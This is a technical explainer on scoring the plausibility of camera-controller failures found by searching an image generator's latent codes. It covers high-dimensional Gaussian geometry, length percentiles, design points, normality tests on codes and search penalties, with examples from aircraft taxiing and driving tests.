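# Latent prior density as a plausibility score for controller failures found with image generators

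## How an image generator is used to find controller failures

A camera-based controller is a program, now usually a neural network, that turns camera images into steering or braking commands. Testing one on real roads and runways is slow and sometimes dangerous, so engineers do much of the testing in simulation, where an image generator can supply the images. The generator is a neural network that has learned from a collection of camera images how to turn a list of random numbers, called the latent code, into a new image of the same sort. A tester can search for codes whose images make the controller fail, instead of drawing codes at random.

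When such a search finds a failure, testers have to decide whether it is worth worrying about. As a shortcut, they often measure how plausible the failure is by the density of the prior at the failing code, which takes one line to compute. The prior is the fixed probability distribution that codes come from in normal use. It is usually the standard Gaussian, where every number in the code is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

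### The loop between camera and controller

Several research groups have used the same small example, an aircraft that taxis using a camera. In the flight simulator X-Plane 11, a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan with a camera on its right wing rolls at 5 metres per second along runway 04 of Grant County International Airport. The aircraft's state consists of its distance from the centre line and the angle between its nose and the direction of the runway. The controller has no direct access to these values, so a network estimates them from the camera image, and a fixed rule turns the estimates into a steering command. A run fails when the aircraft gets more than 10 metres from the centre line, which puts it off the runway.

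Write sₜ for the state at step t, zₜ for the code, G for the generator, C for the controller and f for the equations of motion. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The generator turns the state and the code into an image, G(zₜ, sₜ).
2. The controller turns the image into an action, C(G(zₜ, sₜ)).
3. The equations of motion move the aircraft to its next state, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, C(G(zₜ, sₜ))).
4. If the aircraft is off the runway, the run has failed. If it has reached the end of the test stretch, the run has succeeded. Otherwise the loop starts again from the new state.

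The generator takes the aircraft's state as an input because the image must match the aircraft's position. The latent code determines everything else that affects the image, such as light, weather and marks on the ground. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) describes this division.

Testers run the whole loop, rather than checking the network one image at a time, because a wrong estimate does harm only in some places. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) note that the same error by a fast drone is far worse near a wall than in an empty hallway. On the taxiing aircraft, they found that the dangerous errors occurred when it was near the runway's edge and pointed away from the centre, with little of the runway in view. They took their images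 directly from the flight simulator, and they object that failures found with a learned generator are only as accurate as the generator.

A tester also has to decide how often the latent code changes. A single code per run fixes the conditions at the start, so only the state changes from frame to frame. If each frame gets a new code, the conditions can change completely between frames, and a skid mark can appear and be gone a second later. Cai and colleagues do this for the taxiing aircraft, choosing two new latent variables at every step. Using a new code for each frame multiplies the size of the search space and changes what a failure probability refers to.

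Current generators are much larger than the taxiing work required. *X-World* (2026) presents a video model that generates future footage from a driving action and past footage from several car cameras. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) applies the closed loop from the taxiing work to street driving, connecting a generative video model to a real driving policy and a traffic simulator.

### Searching for the most likely failure

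The search method comes from work on aircraft collision avoidance. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) note in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that in many domains a tester can almost always reach a failure somehow. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into your lane too late for any controller to prevent a crash. They therefore look for the most likely failure, meaning the sequence of disturbances with the highest probability density among all those that end in failure. A disturbance is any random influence on the environment, such as wind or the behaviour of another pilot. They assume that disturbances at different times are independent given the state, so the density of a whole run is the product p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · … over its steps.

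They hand this problem to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. The learner plays the environment and picks the disturbances. Its reward has three parts:

- at every ordinary step, log p(xₜ | sₜ), the log-likelihood of the disturbance it picked;
- at the end of a run that failed, a fixed non-negative bonus;
- at the end of a run that did not fail, a penalty equal to the miss distance, meaning how far the run stayed from failure.

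Adding log-likelihoods is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods, so a learner that maximises total reward also maximises the density of the run. The gap between the bonus and the penalty must be large enough that the learner always puts reaching a failure first. After that, it works only on making the failure more likely, and the reward does not depend on how severe the failure is. The miss distance speeds up learning because the learner can use it to compare how close two harmless runs came to failure.

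*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) applied the method to the taxiing aircraft, with changes to the image as the disturbances. The controller takes greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. In 400 simulations under ordinary conditions, with four kinds of cloud, the aircraft started up to 5 metres off centre and was never more than about 1 metre off after 20 seconds.

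Even a picture that small has 128 pixels, too many for this kind of learner to search over in every frame. So the learner picks only δ, the largest change allowed to any pixel, and the direction in which to push the steering. The verification tool Marabou then finds the pattern of changes within that limit that moves the controller's output furthest. The likelihood of the disturbance is the value at δ of a normal density centred on zero.

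With δ held to 0.02, the aircraft stayed within 5 metres of the centre line, and at 0.027 it still did not fail. At 0.028, the search found a failure that took it off the runway in 26 steps. At 0.035, a constant push to one side was not enough, and the search found a less obvious failure in which the aircraft steered right, then hard left across the centre line through a gap between two painted dashes. When Julian and colleagues replayed the same policy from other starting points, the runs that crossed between dashes reached the edge of the runway and the others stayed on. This finding about the controller is useful even without a likelihood.

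The baseline replaced Marabou with random search. At each step it tried 5,000 random patterns, with the same limit of 0.035, and kept the most disruptive one. The aircraft never got past 5 metres, which shows how much the verification tool contributes. The comparison also exposes a weakness in the likelihood, which depends only on the size of the largest pixel change. A pattern that Marabou has tuned against this particular network scores the same as random speckle with the same δ, although a noisy camera would produce the speckle and almost never the tuned pattern.

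The scores can mislead in another way, which matters later for latent codes. These are the failed runs in which the learner could only push fully one way or the other at each step. The last column is a recalculation.

| Largest pixel change | Steps to failure | Log-likelihood, Julian and colleagues | Log-likelihood per unit of brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.028 | 26 | −125.8 | −6.1 |
| 0.029 | 24 | −123.0 | −12.5 |
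| 0.035 | 21 | −147.9 | −51.2 |
| 0.040 | 11 | −98.1 | −47.5 |

In the published figures, the failure with the strongest disturbances is the most likely because it ends soonest. Those figures match a normal density with a standard deviation of 0.01 and with δ measured in standard deviations. If δ is measured in units of brightness instead, each step adds log 100, about 4.6, to the log density. Longer runs gain more, so the change of unit alone makes the gentlest run the most likely. A density is probability per unit, so log densities can't be used to rank runs with different numbers of steps until someone has justified the unit.

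In practice, "most likely failure" also means the most likely one the search found. With six options per step and the same limit of 0.035, the tree search returned a 46-step failure with a log-likelihood of −249.5. The 21-step failure in the table scored about 100 higher and used only pushes that were still available, so this search could have found it. Deep Q-learning, which trains a network to predict the value of each option, scored −166.7 with six options, better than the tree search, but did worse than the tree search with two.

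### From pixel noise to a generator's code

Pixel noise is a poor model of what goes wrong with a camera's view because it misses meaningful changes, such as those in lighting or skid marks. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) make this criticism of the earlier taxi study in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. They replaced the camera with a generator that takes the aircraft's state and a code of two numbers. They trained it on 10,000 of the small greyscale pictures, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway. The code was meant to capture what the state leaves out, chiefly how much of a centre-line dash is in view.

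In training, each of the code's two numbers was drawn from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) mistakenly calls this code Gaussian. When Katz and colleagues examined their first verification results, they noticed that codes near the edge of the square often gave images with artefacts, so they cut the range to −0.8 to 0.8. The smaller square keeps 64 per cent of the prior's probability. Under a uniform prior, the bad codes had the same density as the good ones, so no score based on that density could have told them apart.

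They joined the generator to the controller and proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from a large region of starting states, for every image the generator can make from the allowed codes. It settles near the centre line within 16 seconds if it starts within 10 metres of the centre and 10 degrees of straight ahead. They did not look for failures, and mention that possible use in only one sentence at the end.

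The idea of scoring failures by latent density comes from combining these two papers. The latent code becomes the disturbance in the search from Julian and colleagues, and it is given a Gaussian prior. The likelihood term in the reward is then the log density of the codes, which for a standard Gaussian is a constant minus half the squared length of each code. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021) uses a similar objective for the paths of cars instead of images. It searches latent codes for collisions and penalizes codes that are unlikely under the prior. Without such a penalty, a search tends to drift toward unlikely codes. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) points out that repeatedly adding small random changes to codes spreads them further and further from the Gaussian that the generator expects.

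### What the code is in four kinds of generator

Katz and colleagues used a generative adversarial network, which pairs a generator with a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, and the generator trains until the discriminator can no longer do so. The code is the random vector given to the generator as input, and it is often much shorter than the image. The basic design includes no way to recover the code from an image.

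A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which maps each image to a narrow probability distribution over codes, and a decoder, which maps codes back to images. Each code is a compressed description of an image. Training rewards faithful reconstruction and penalises distributions that differ from the prior.

A normalizing flow is a chain of reversible steps, so each image has exactly one code. The code has as many numbers as the image (128 for the taxi pictures). The flow also gives the exact density of each image.

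Diffusion models start from Gaussian noise and remove it step by step to produce an image. Many versions add fresh noise along the way, but a deterministic sampler, which *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) calls the implicit version, uses randomness only to draw the initial noise, and that noise is the code. Latent diffusion models remove the noise in the compressed space of an autoencoder, then decode the result into an image.

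### Four meanings of "plausible"

People who call a generated failure plausible may mean any of four properties, and they can easily switch between them without noticing.

The property that takes the least computation is the density of the code under the prior. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) gives a formula for a Gaussian disturbance of the code, in which the density depends only on the disturbance's length. The traffic study's claim that its penalty encourages plausibility refers to this density. But high density doesn't make a code a common draw, because in many dimensions nearly all random codes lie far from the point where the density peaks.

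The density of an image, as distinct from that of its code, is how thickly the generator's outputs gather around it. This depends on how the generator transforms the space of codes, so two codes of equal length can give images of very different density. *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) comes closer to this sense of density. It evaluates a code by how anomalous its decoded output is, and the paper notes that the method would raise the output's likelihood directly if that likelihood were known.

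An image is realistic if an informed person would accept it as one the camera could have taken. Katz and colleagues mean roughly this by plausible images, which for them are images that look like a runway. *Drive&Gen* (2025) notes persistent doubts about the realism of synthetic sensor data in simulated driving.

A safety case ultimately needs to show how often the aircraft would meet these conditions in operation. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, say that experts or data can supply a disturbance model that reflects the probabilities in the real environment. There is no such basis for assuming that a generator's prior reflects those probabilities. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work, so their generator may be unable to produce a wet runway at dusk, however often it rains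 at the airport. Conversely, a perfectly realistic image of a runway with a fresh oil spill might show conditions found in only one landing in ten thousand.

### Two uses for the same density

Corso and colleagues separate three jobs in safety testing: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. When the tests use an image generator, the prior density of the latent code is relevant to two tasks. One is judging how seriously to take a failure the tester has already found. Here the density serves as a plausibility score, and its usefulness depends on which kind of plausibility it tracks.

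The other task is to estimate how often the controller fails when codes are sampled from the prior. Finding a single failure, however likely, doesn't provide that estimate. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) argues that search methods, including adaptive stress testing, tend to settle on one failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) makes the same criticism of models that generate only one or a few of the most likely failures. When failures are rare, the tester samples codes from another distribution that produces failures more often, then corrects each sample with a weight whose numerator is the prior density. This correction is valid whether or not a high density makes an image look real.

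## Computing the density score and reading it in many dimensions

### The formula

Under the standard Gaussian prior, each of the d numbers in a latent code z has density exp(−zᵢ²/2)/√(2π). The numbers are independent, so the density of the whole code is the product of these d densities, and its logarithm is the latent density score:

log p(z) = −½‖z‖² − (d/2) log 2π

Here ‖z‖² is the squared length of the code, which is the sum of the squares of its numbers. The last term is the same for every code, so it does not affect comparisons between single codes from one generator. For d = 128, it is 117.6 nats. A nat is the unit for logarithms with base e, and a difference of 1 nat is a factor of about 2.7 in density.

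The score depends only on the code's length, so shuffling the 128 numbers, flipping their signs or rotating the whole code doesn't change it. In polar coordinates, the code has one length and 127 angles, and the angles don't affect the score. If the codes for a glare failure and a worn-paint failure have the same length, the two failures get the same score.

### Why random codes stay away from the densest point

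The score is highest at the origin, the code whose numbers are all zero, but random codes gather there only when there are very few dimensions. About 39 per cent of codes lie within distance 1 of the origin when d = 2, compared with about 3 in 10¹⁰⁹ when d = 128.

The squared length of a random code follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. It is the sum of d independent squared numbers, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean d and variance 2d. For d = 128, the mean is 128 and the standard deviation is 16. A code of squared length 128 scores −181.6 and the origin scores −117.6, so the origin is 64 nats above a typical code. This makes the density at the origin about 6 × 10²⁷ times as high.

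Such a large ratio doesn't help because of how volume grows with radius. The density on a thin shell of codes at distance 5.7 from the origin is e⁴⁸ times higher, about 7 × 10²⁰, than on an equally thin shell twice as far out, at 11.3. But a shell's volume grows with the 127th power of its radius, so the outer shell has 2¹²⁷ times the volume, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A random code is therefore about 2 × 10¹⁷ times more likely to land in the outer shell. The two effects balance at a radius of √(d − 1), here 11.27, beyond which the density falls faster than the volume grows.

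The typical set is the region around that radius that holds nearly all the probability. As d grows, this shell moves outward but its thickness barely changes, because the standard deviation of a code's length stays near 0.7 in high dimensions.

Current generators use codes with far more than 128 numbers. Seo, Veer and colleagues (*STRESSDREAM*, 2026) search the initial noise of video models for robot and driving failures. That noise has about 50,000 dimensions in one model and a million in another. They warn that the zero vector has high density although the prior almost never produces it. In a million dimensions, a random code typically has length 1,000, give or take 0.7, and the zero vector's log density is about 500,000 nats higher than that code's.

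*Linear Combinations of Latents in Generative Models* (Bodin, Stere and colleagues, 2024) gives the log density at the origin for two image generators as −33,875 and −135,503. These values are the constant term of the formula, so they correspond to codes of 36,864 and 147,456 numbers. Typical codes score about 18,400 and 73,700 nats lower, respectively.

A tester can leave the typical set by accident, for example by averaging two failing codes to see what they have in common. In 100 dimensions, as White (2016) notes in *Sampling Generative Networks*, random codes have lengths close to 10, but the midpoint of two of them has a length of only about 7, more than four standard deviations below the mean. The midpoint scores about 25 nats better than either failing code, even though only about 7 in a million random codes are as short.

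### A percentile that counts both tails

Suppose a search in 128 dimensions has returned three failures, with squared lengths of 40, 130 and 200.

| Squared length | Latent density score | Random codes at least as extreme | Two-sided percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −137.6 | 4 in 10¹⁵ are as short | 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 130 | −182.6 | 43 in 100 are as long | 0.87 |
| 200 | −217.6 | 1 in 20,000 are as long | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |

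Density ranks the codes in the order of the table, with the shortest as the most plausible. The tail probabilities rank them differently. A squared length of 130 is ordinary. A squared length of 200 or more is rare, occurring about 50 times in a million draws, and one of 40 or less is about ten billion times rarer than that.

The last column turns the tail probabilities into one number. Let F be the share of random codes with a squared length no greater than that of the code in question. The two-sided percentile is then

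2 · min(F, 1 − F).

It is 1 for a code of median length and falls towards 0 as the code gets shorter or longer. The density score falls only as the code gets longer.

Statistical software computes F directly from the chi-squared distribution. For long codes, the tester should compute the upper tail directly (the "survival function") instead of subtracting F from 1, because the subtraction rounds to zero when the tail is tiny. The usual shortcut, counting standard deviations and looking them up in a normal table, is very inaccurate this far from the mean. It makes the code of squared length 40 seem over four million times more common than it is, and the code of squared length 200 about 14 times rarer.

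A useful report gives the dimension d, the squared length, its percentile, and which side of the shell the code is on, for example "squared length 40 in 128 dimensions, shorter than all but 4 in 10¹⁵ random codes". The side suggests the cause, since codes that are too short usually come from a search that rewarded density, and codes that are too long from one that drifted outward as it added random changes. Seo and colleagues add a penalty of (‖z‖ − √d)² to the search, which pulls codes back towards the shell from either side.

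A tester can use the percentile only to identify codes whose lengths the generator rarely or never gets in normal use. A code of ordinary length can still be nothing like a random draw in other respects. A percentile of 0.87 is also not the probability of a failure, since failures may be one in a million among codes of that length.

### Many frames

When every frame gets its own independent code, the scores of the frames add up. Over T frames,

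log p(z₁, …, z_T) = −½(‖z₁‖² + … + ‖z_T‖²) − (Td/2) log 2π.

The whole run behaves like a single code with T times d numbers. With 20 frames of 128 numbers, the total squared length is 2,560 give or take 72, and a run made entirely of zero codes scores 1,280 nats above a typical run. This gap grows in proportion to Td, while the ordinary spread of scores grows only with the square root of Td, so as Td increases, the densest run falls farther outside the range of runs that sampling would produce.

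Small distortions also add up over a run. If a search shortens every code by 5 per cent, each frame is 0.8 standard deviations below the mean, too little to notice. Over 100 frames, the total is 7.8 standard deviations too low, and the run's log density has risen by about 620 nats. It is therefore worth computing the percentile for the whole run, using the chi-squared distribution with Td degrees of freedom.

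The total can hide a single implausible frame, though. Only one in a billion random codes has a squared length above 250, yet one frame with that squared length in a run of 100 moves the total by less than one standard deviation. So the tester should also report the most extreme frame's percentile, multiplied by the number of frames, because the smallest percentile in 100 frames would be about 0.01 by chance.

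As with the pixel-noise failures, a tester can't use the scores to rank runs with different numbers of frames. Each extra frame lowers the score by 117.6 nats even if its code is zero, so 12 frames of typical codes score higher than 20 frames of zeros, although zero is the code with the highest density. Percentiles avoid this because they rank each run only against random runs with the same number of frames.

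### The most likely failure and a typical failure

To see which failing codes a search will return, suppose that only one direction in a 128-dimensional latent space matters to the controller. Let a be the code's component along that direction. The run fails whenever a exceeds 4, and the other 127 directions change the picture without affecting the outcome. Under the prior, a is a standard normal variable, so about 3.2 in every 100,000 codes fail.

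The most likely failure has a just above 4 and zeros in all the other directions, so its squared length is about 16. A typical failure, meaning a failing code drawn at random from the prior, has a squared length of about 145, give or take 16. When a is above 4, it averages 4.23 and its square averages 17.9. The failure condition doesn't constrain the other 127 components, so they remain standard normal and add 127 on average.

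| | Most likely failure | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Component in the failing direction | 4 | about 4.2 |
| Squared length of the rest | 0 | about 127 |
| Total squared length | 16 | about 145 |
| Random codes at least as extreme | 2 in 10³⁵ are as short | 14 in 100 are as long |

The typical failure passes the length test comfortably. It is an ordinary random code except that one component is about 4.2. It lies about 11 units from the most likely failure, almost three times the distance between the most likely failure and the origin.

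A search that rewards density moves from the typical failure to the most likely one. In adaptive stress testing, a learner that has found a typical failure can still gain about 64.5 nats of reward. Less than 1 nat comes from moving *a* back to the threshold. The other 63.5 come from setting the 127 irrelevant components to zero, which removes ordinary variation from the image and has nothing to do with why the controller failed. A search that stops early ends partway along this path, so a failure's score depends partly on how long the search ran.

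In two dimensions, the most likely failure would still have a squared length of 16, and a typical failure would be close to that, at about 19. Treating the most likely failure as representative can therefore work well for a few wind gusts but fail for an image generator's latent code, which has many more dimensions.

The most likely failure is still useful. Its latent code is zero in every coordinate that doesn't affect the failure, so the remaining coordinates isolate the cause. If failures fall into several separate regions, the densest code from each makes a short list that a person can review. The code's length also limits how far the system can be from failing, since a failing code of length 4 proves that the nearest failure is at most 4 units from the origin.

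Finding a failure at a latent code of length 4 doesn't prove that no shorter code fails, because the search may have missed one. Ruling that out would take a proof covering every shorter code. Even with such a proof, we would know very little about how often the controller fails, since codes shorter than 4 hold only 2 in 10³⁵ of the prior's probability.

Ranking regions by their densest codes can also lead a tester to fix a rarer fault first. Suppose the controller has a second fault, which occurs when the code's component along any one of 100 other directions exceeds 4.5. The densest code for this fault has a squared length of 20.25, so it scores about 2 nats below the densest code for the original fault. But the second fault occurs about ten times as often, because there are 100 ways to trigger it.

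### What structural engineers call the design point

Structural engineers faced this problem long before anyone tested controllers with image generators. They model uncertain loads and material strengths as random variables, convert them to independent standard Gaussians and ask which combinations make a structure fail. The failing combination with the highest probability density is the design point. Broccardo and Royset, in *Beyond the Design Point*, define it as the point closest to the origin on the boundary between safety and failure. Its distance from the origin is the reliability index β. They describe the design point as the most likely way to reach the boundary, not the state to expect once the structure has failed.

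If the boundary is flat, the failure probability is exactly the chance that a single standard Gaussian variable exceeds β. The boundary in the example above is flat, so β = 4 gives a probability of 3.2 in 100,000 regardless of the number of irrelevant directions. The distance to the design point can therefore give the right probability even when the design point looks unlike any failure that would ever occur.

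With a curved boundary, the same β can correspond to a very different failure probability. Suppose another controller fails for every code longer than 4, whatever its direction. Its nearest failures are also 4 units from the origin, so it has the same β. But nearly every random code in 128 dimensions is longer than 4, so its failure probability is practically 1, compared with 3.2 in 100,000 for the previous controller.

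*Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (Wang, Katsevich and Tong, 2026) studies a formula that corrects for the curvature of the boundary at the design point. The term that usually dominates its error bound is the number of dimensions divided by the distance to the design point (for a standard Gaussian), times a measure of how quickly the curvature changes nearby. With 128 dimensions and a distance of 4, the first two factors come to about 32, so the bound is small only if the curvature hardly changes. A tester rarely knows whether this is true when the boundary depends on both a generator and a neural controller.

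According to the same work, when the approximation holds, failures spread out from the design point in a Gaussian along the boundary and go past it by an exponentially distributed amount. For the threshold of 4, the typical failure therefore has 127 random Gaussian components along the boundary and an average overshoot of 0.23.

Katafygiotis and Zuev (2008), in *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems*, used the geometry of high-dimensional Gaussians to question whether the design point matters in strongly nonlinear problems. According to *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022), they argued that most of the failure probability in high dimensions comes from regions with low density but large volume. They gave the name Important Ring to the shell where the probability concentrates.

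Later work mostly agrees that the problem comes from high dimension and nonlinearity together. Valdebenito, Pradlwarter and Schuëller (2010), in *The role of the design point for calculating failure probabilities*, found that approximate methods may be unsuitable for problems with both properties, and that simulation usually suits them better. However, Alibrandi, Alani and Koh (2015), in *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis*, think the flat-boundary approximation may work well in many high-dimensional engineering problems. They also point out that random samples lie in a thin shell and close to its equator, so they are nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance. In the example, a random code of length 11.3 has a component of only about 1 in the failing direction, which is why a value of 4 is rare even though the code is much longer than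 that.

The design point still matters in low-dimensional problems. According to *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026), its neighbourhood often contributes much of the failure probability in these problems, and a sampling method that misses this region tends to underestimate that probability.

Broccardo and Royset want to supplement the design point with a mean failure point, meant to represent the system's state after it fails. When the boundary is flat, this point lies in the same direction as the design point, slightly farther out. For β = 4, it is 4.23 from the origin, with a squared length of 17.9. In 128 dimensions, that is still far too close to the origin for a typical failure. Averaging over failures cancels the components that vary between them, as it does at White's midpoints, so a tester who wants to see a typical failure has to sample one.

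The best argument for using the design point is that it helps explain failures. *SORM, Design Points, Subset Simulation, and Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2021) argues that a probability alone is not enough to understand why structures fail, and that design points can explain why. This seems right for controllers too, as long as nobody mistakes the image at the design point for what the camera would see.

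A tester can turn the explanation into realistic examples with a few extra simulations. The tester measures the direction and length of the densest failing code, draws new random codes, sets each one's component in that direction to slightly more than that length, and runs the controller on the resulting images. If nearly all of these codes fail, the boundary is close to flat over the range that random codes cover, and the new images show what typical failures of this kind look like. If most of them pass, the densest code represents only a small pocket of failures, and its score should carry little weight.

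## Tests and search penalties that look beyond the length of the code

A code can have a typical length and still look nothing like a random draw. For example, a code made up of 36,864 ones has a squared length of 36,864, the average for random codes of that size, so its density is ordinary and its two-sided percentile is about 1. Bodin and colleagues gave constant codes of the most likely length to two text-to-image models, Stable Diffusion 2.1 (which uses codes of this size) and Stable Diffusion 3. Both models produced failed images from these codes but realistic images from a random code rescaled to the same length. The models had trained on noise whose numbers vary, unlike those in a constant code.

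### Testing the numbers inside a code

Bodin and colleagues propose treating a single code as a large sample. A standard statistical test can then check whether its numbers look like independent Gaussian draws. They recommend the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which works like this:

1. For every value x, find the share of the code's numbers that are at most x.
2. Compare it with the share that a standard Gaussian would give.
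3. Take the largest gap between the two and compute its p-value, which is the chance that a real random code has a gap at least as large.

They reject a code when the p-value is below 0.001. For long codes, this happens when the gap exceeds about 1.95/√d, which is 0.010 for a code of 36,864 numbers. The constant code has a gap of 0.84, because none of its numbers are below 1 and a Gaussian would put 84 per cent of them there.

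As with the length percentile, a tester who checks every frame of a run should multiply the smallest p-value by the number of frames.

In an appendix, they compare six measures on real random codes and on nine kinds of code that give failed images. The faulty codes include the zero code, constant codes, an evenly spaced ramp, and random codes that they shifted, stretched or partly overwrote with repeats.

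| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | Separated all nine kinds from real codes, by the widest margin |
| Cramér–von Mises test | Separated all nine kinds from real codes |
| Chi-square test on a 30-bin histogram | Very low p-values for all nine kinds, but also for many real codes |
| Shapiro–Wilk test | High p-values for several of the faulty kinds |
| Density of the code | Failed to separate them, and sometimes scored faulty codes far above real ones |
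| Likelihood of the length | Detected some codes of unusual length and missed most of the faulty kinds |

In one of the harder cases, 1 per cent of a random code's numbers were multiplied by five, and the whole code was then rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The rescaling gives the code a perfect length but leaves the other 99 per cent of its numbers about 10 per cent too small, which a test of length alone would miss. The resulting gap is about 0.023, more than twice the threshold.

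The poor result for Shapiro–Wilk is surprising, since statisticians often rate it among the most powerful normality tests. Bodin and colleagues suspect the sample size is the cause, because most comparisons of these tests use no more than a few thousand numbers. Another likely reason is that Shapiro–Wilk ignores the mean and spread by design, so it can't detect a code that has only been shifted or stretched.

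The length percentile is still needed alongside the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. If every number in a 36,864-number code is 2 per cent too large in magnitude, the gap grows by only about 0.005, usually too little for a rejection, but the code is more than five standard deviations too long. The test is also weak on short codes. With 128 numbers, the gap must exceed about 0.17 for a rejection, so the test would miss most codes whose numbers were all 0.3 too high. Bodin and colleagues also warn that such tests may be stricter than a given network needs, so a rejected code can still give a good image.

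The test also ignores the order of the values in the code. It rejects the evenly spaced ramp only because evenly spaced values aren't Gaussian. Sorting a random code from smallest to largest leaves its density, length and p-value unchanged, although the generator then receives a smooth gradient instead of noise.

### Codes that come from real images

To start a search from a real camera image, testers must first find its code. With a deterministic sampler, they can do this by running the generator backwards, which is called inversion. Bodin and colleagues inverted 200 random photographs from 50 ImageNet classes, using Stable Diffusion 2.1 and various numbers of inversion steps. With few steps, the regenerated photographs were poor and most p-values were 10⁻⁵⁰ or lower. More steps improved the photographs and raised the p-values to levels that truly random codes reach by chance.

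However, many codes reproduced their photograph well and still failed the test. When Bodin and colleagues blended pairs of codes from the same class, such codes produced low-quality blends. They avoided many of these by using only codes that both reproduced their photograph and had a p-value above 0.001. A blend usually failed the test if either of its source codes did, with a correlation of 0.79 between the blend passing and the worse of the two codes passing. In the extreme case of one-step inversion, a code can reproduce its photograph perfectly if generation also takes one step, but blending two such codes just lays one photograph over the other.

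A search changes its starting code much as blending does, so the starting code is worth testing before the search begins. Otherwise the tester may blame the search or the controller for a fault that was already in the code.

Bodin and colleagues also give a correction for averages, which are too short when the codes are independent. If a new code is a weighted sum of random codes with weights w₁, w₂, …, dividing it by √(w₁² + w₂² + …) makes it an exact draw from the standard Gaussian. For a plain average of K codes, this means multiplying by √K. They averaged the codes of 3 to 25 photographs from one class and used an image classifier to check whether the result still belonged to that class. It did for 0.3 per cent of the uncorrected averages and 46.3 per cent of the corrected ones. Rescaling the average to length √d gave 44.6 per cent, so most of the improvement came from correcting the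 length.

This correction is risky for failing codes, because they aren't independent draws from the whole prior. In the 128-dimensional example above, every failing code has a component of about 4.2 in the failing direction. Averaging two of them leaves that component at about 4.2, and the correction then raises it to about 6, a value that random codes exceed about once in a billion draws. With 25 failing codes, the correction would raise it to about 21.

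### Four ways to restrain a search

A test applied after a search can only discard failures, which wastes the simulations that found them. A tester can avoid this waste by restraining the search as it runs. Let S(z) measure how close the code z brings the controller to failure, and let λ be a weight that the tester chooses.

| Method | What the search does | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Density reward | Maximises S(z) − (λ/2)‖z‖² | Any code that is too short, including zero |
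| Length penalty | Maximises S(z) − λ(‖z‖ − √d)² | Any pattern of about the right length, including a constant |
| Projection | Rescales z to length √d after each step | Any pattern of exactly that length |
| Several penalties | Subtracts a penalty for each chosen statistic | Any pattern that none of the statistics measures |

In 921,600 dimensions, a typical code has length 960. With λ = 1, the density reward pulls such a code towards zero with a gradient of length 960, while the length penalty exerts almost no pull. At this λ, the length penalty is also very close to the log density of the code's length, apart from a constant. It therefore rewards codes for having a common length, which many testers think the density reward does.

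Projection has no weight to tune, and a tester can combine it with any of the other methods.

### A density reward for traffic

STRIVE, the search method in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, rewards codes that have high density under the learned prior. It tests a planner, the program that chooses a self-driving car's path, by making other vehicles collide with the car. It starts from a recorded street scene, finds a code for each vehicle that reproduces its recorded motion, and then adjusts the codes to cause a collision.

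Its prior isn't the standard Gaussian. A network takes each vehicle's past motion and the local map and outputs a separate Gaussian for that vehicle, with its own mean and spread. The density therefore measures how far a code is from what the network expects of this vehicle in this place. For N vehicles, the penalty is

−(1/N) · Σ γᵢ log p(zᵢ | past motion, map).

The weight γᵢ is close to 1 for vehicles far from the planner's car and falls towards 0 for the one about to hit it. The designers added this weight because the training data contains no collisions, and they found that a large density penalty made it hard for any vehicle to collide. A second penalty, on each code's squared distance from its starting point, uses the same weights.

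Both penalties are therefore weakest for the vehicle that causes the crash, and they mostly keep the other vehicles' driving normal. A simple model of vehicle dynamics inside the decoder keeps the crash-causing vehicle's motion physically possible, though the motion can still be very strange.

Against a planner that reacts to traffic, the search raised the share of scenes with collisions from 1.2 to 27.4 per cent. The negative log density of the attacker's code averaged 323.4 for STRIVE and 962.9 for a baseline that directly changes the acceleration of one chosen car. Part of this difference arises because STRIVE searches among the traffic model's own codes, whereas the baseline's trajectories had to be fitted to the model afterwards. Other measures also favoured STRIVE, whose attackers accelerated about half as hard and left the drivable area in 10.8 per cent of cases, compared with 16.5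 per cent for the baseline.

The comparison supports the claim that STRIVE's attackers are more plausible than the baseline's. To know whether 323.4 is ordinary, a tester would also need the scores of codes drawn at random from the same prior.

### Three penalties for video noise

StressDream, the method of Seo and colleagues, uses several penalties as well as projection. It searches a video world model, which takes recent camera frames and a robot's planned actions and generates a video of what might happen next. The tester describes a bad outcome in words, such as "a collision occurs", and a vision-language model, which answers questions about images and video, judges whether the video shows that outcome. The score is the log probability of a "yes" answer minus the log probability of a "no" answer.

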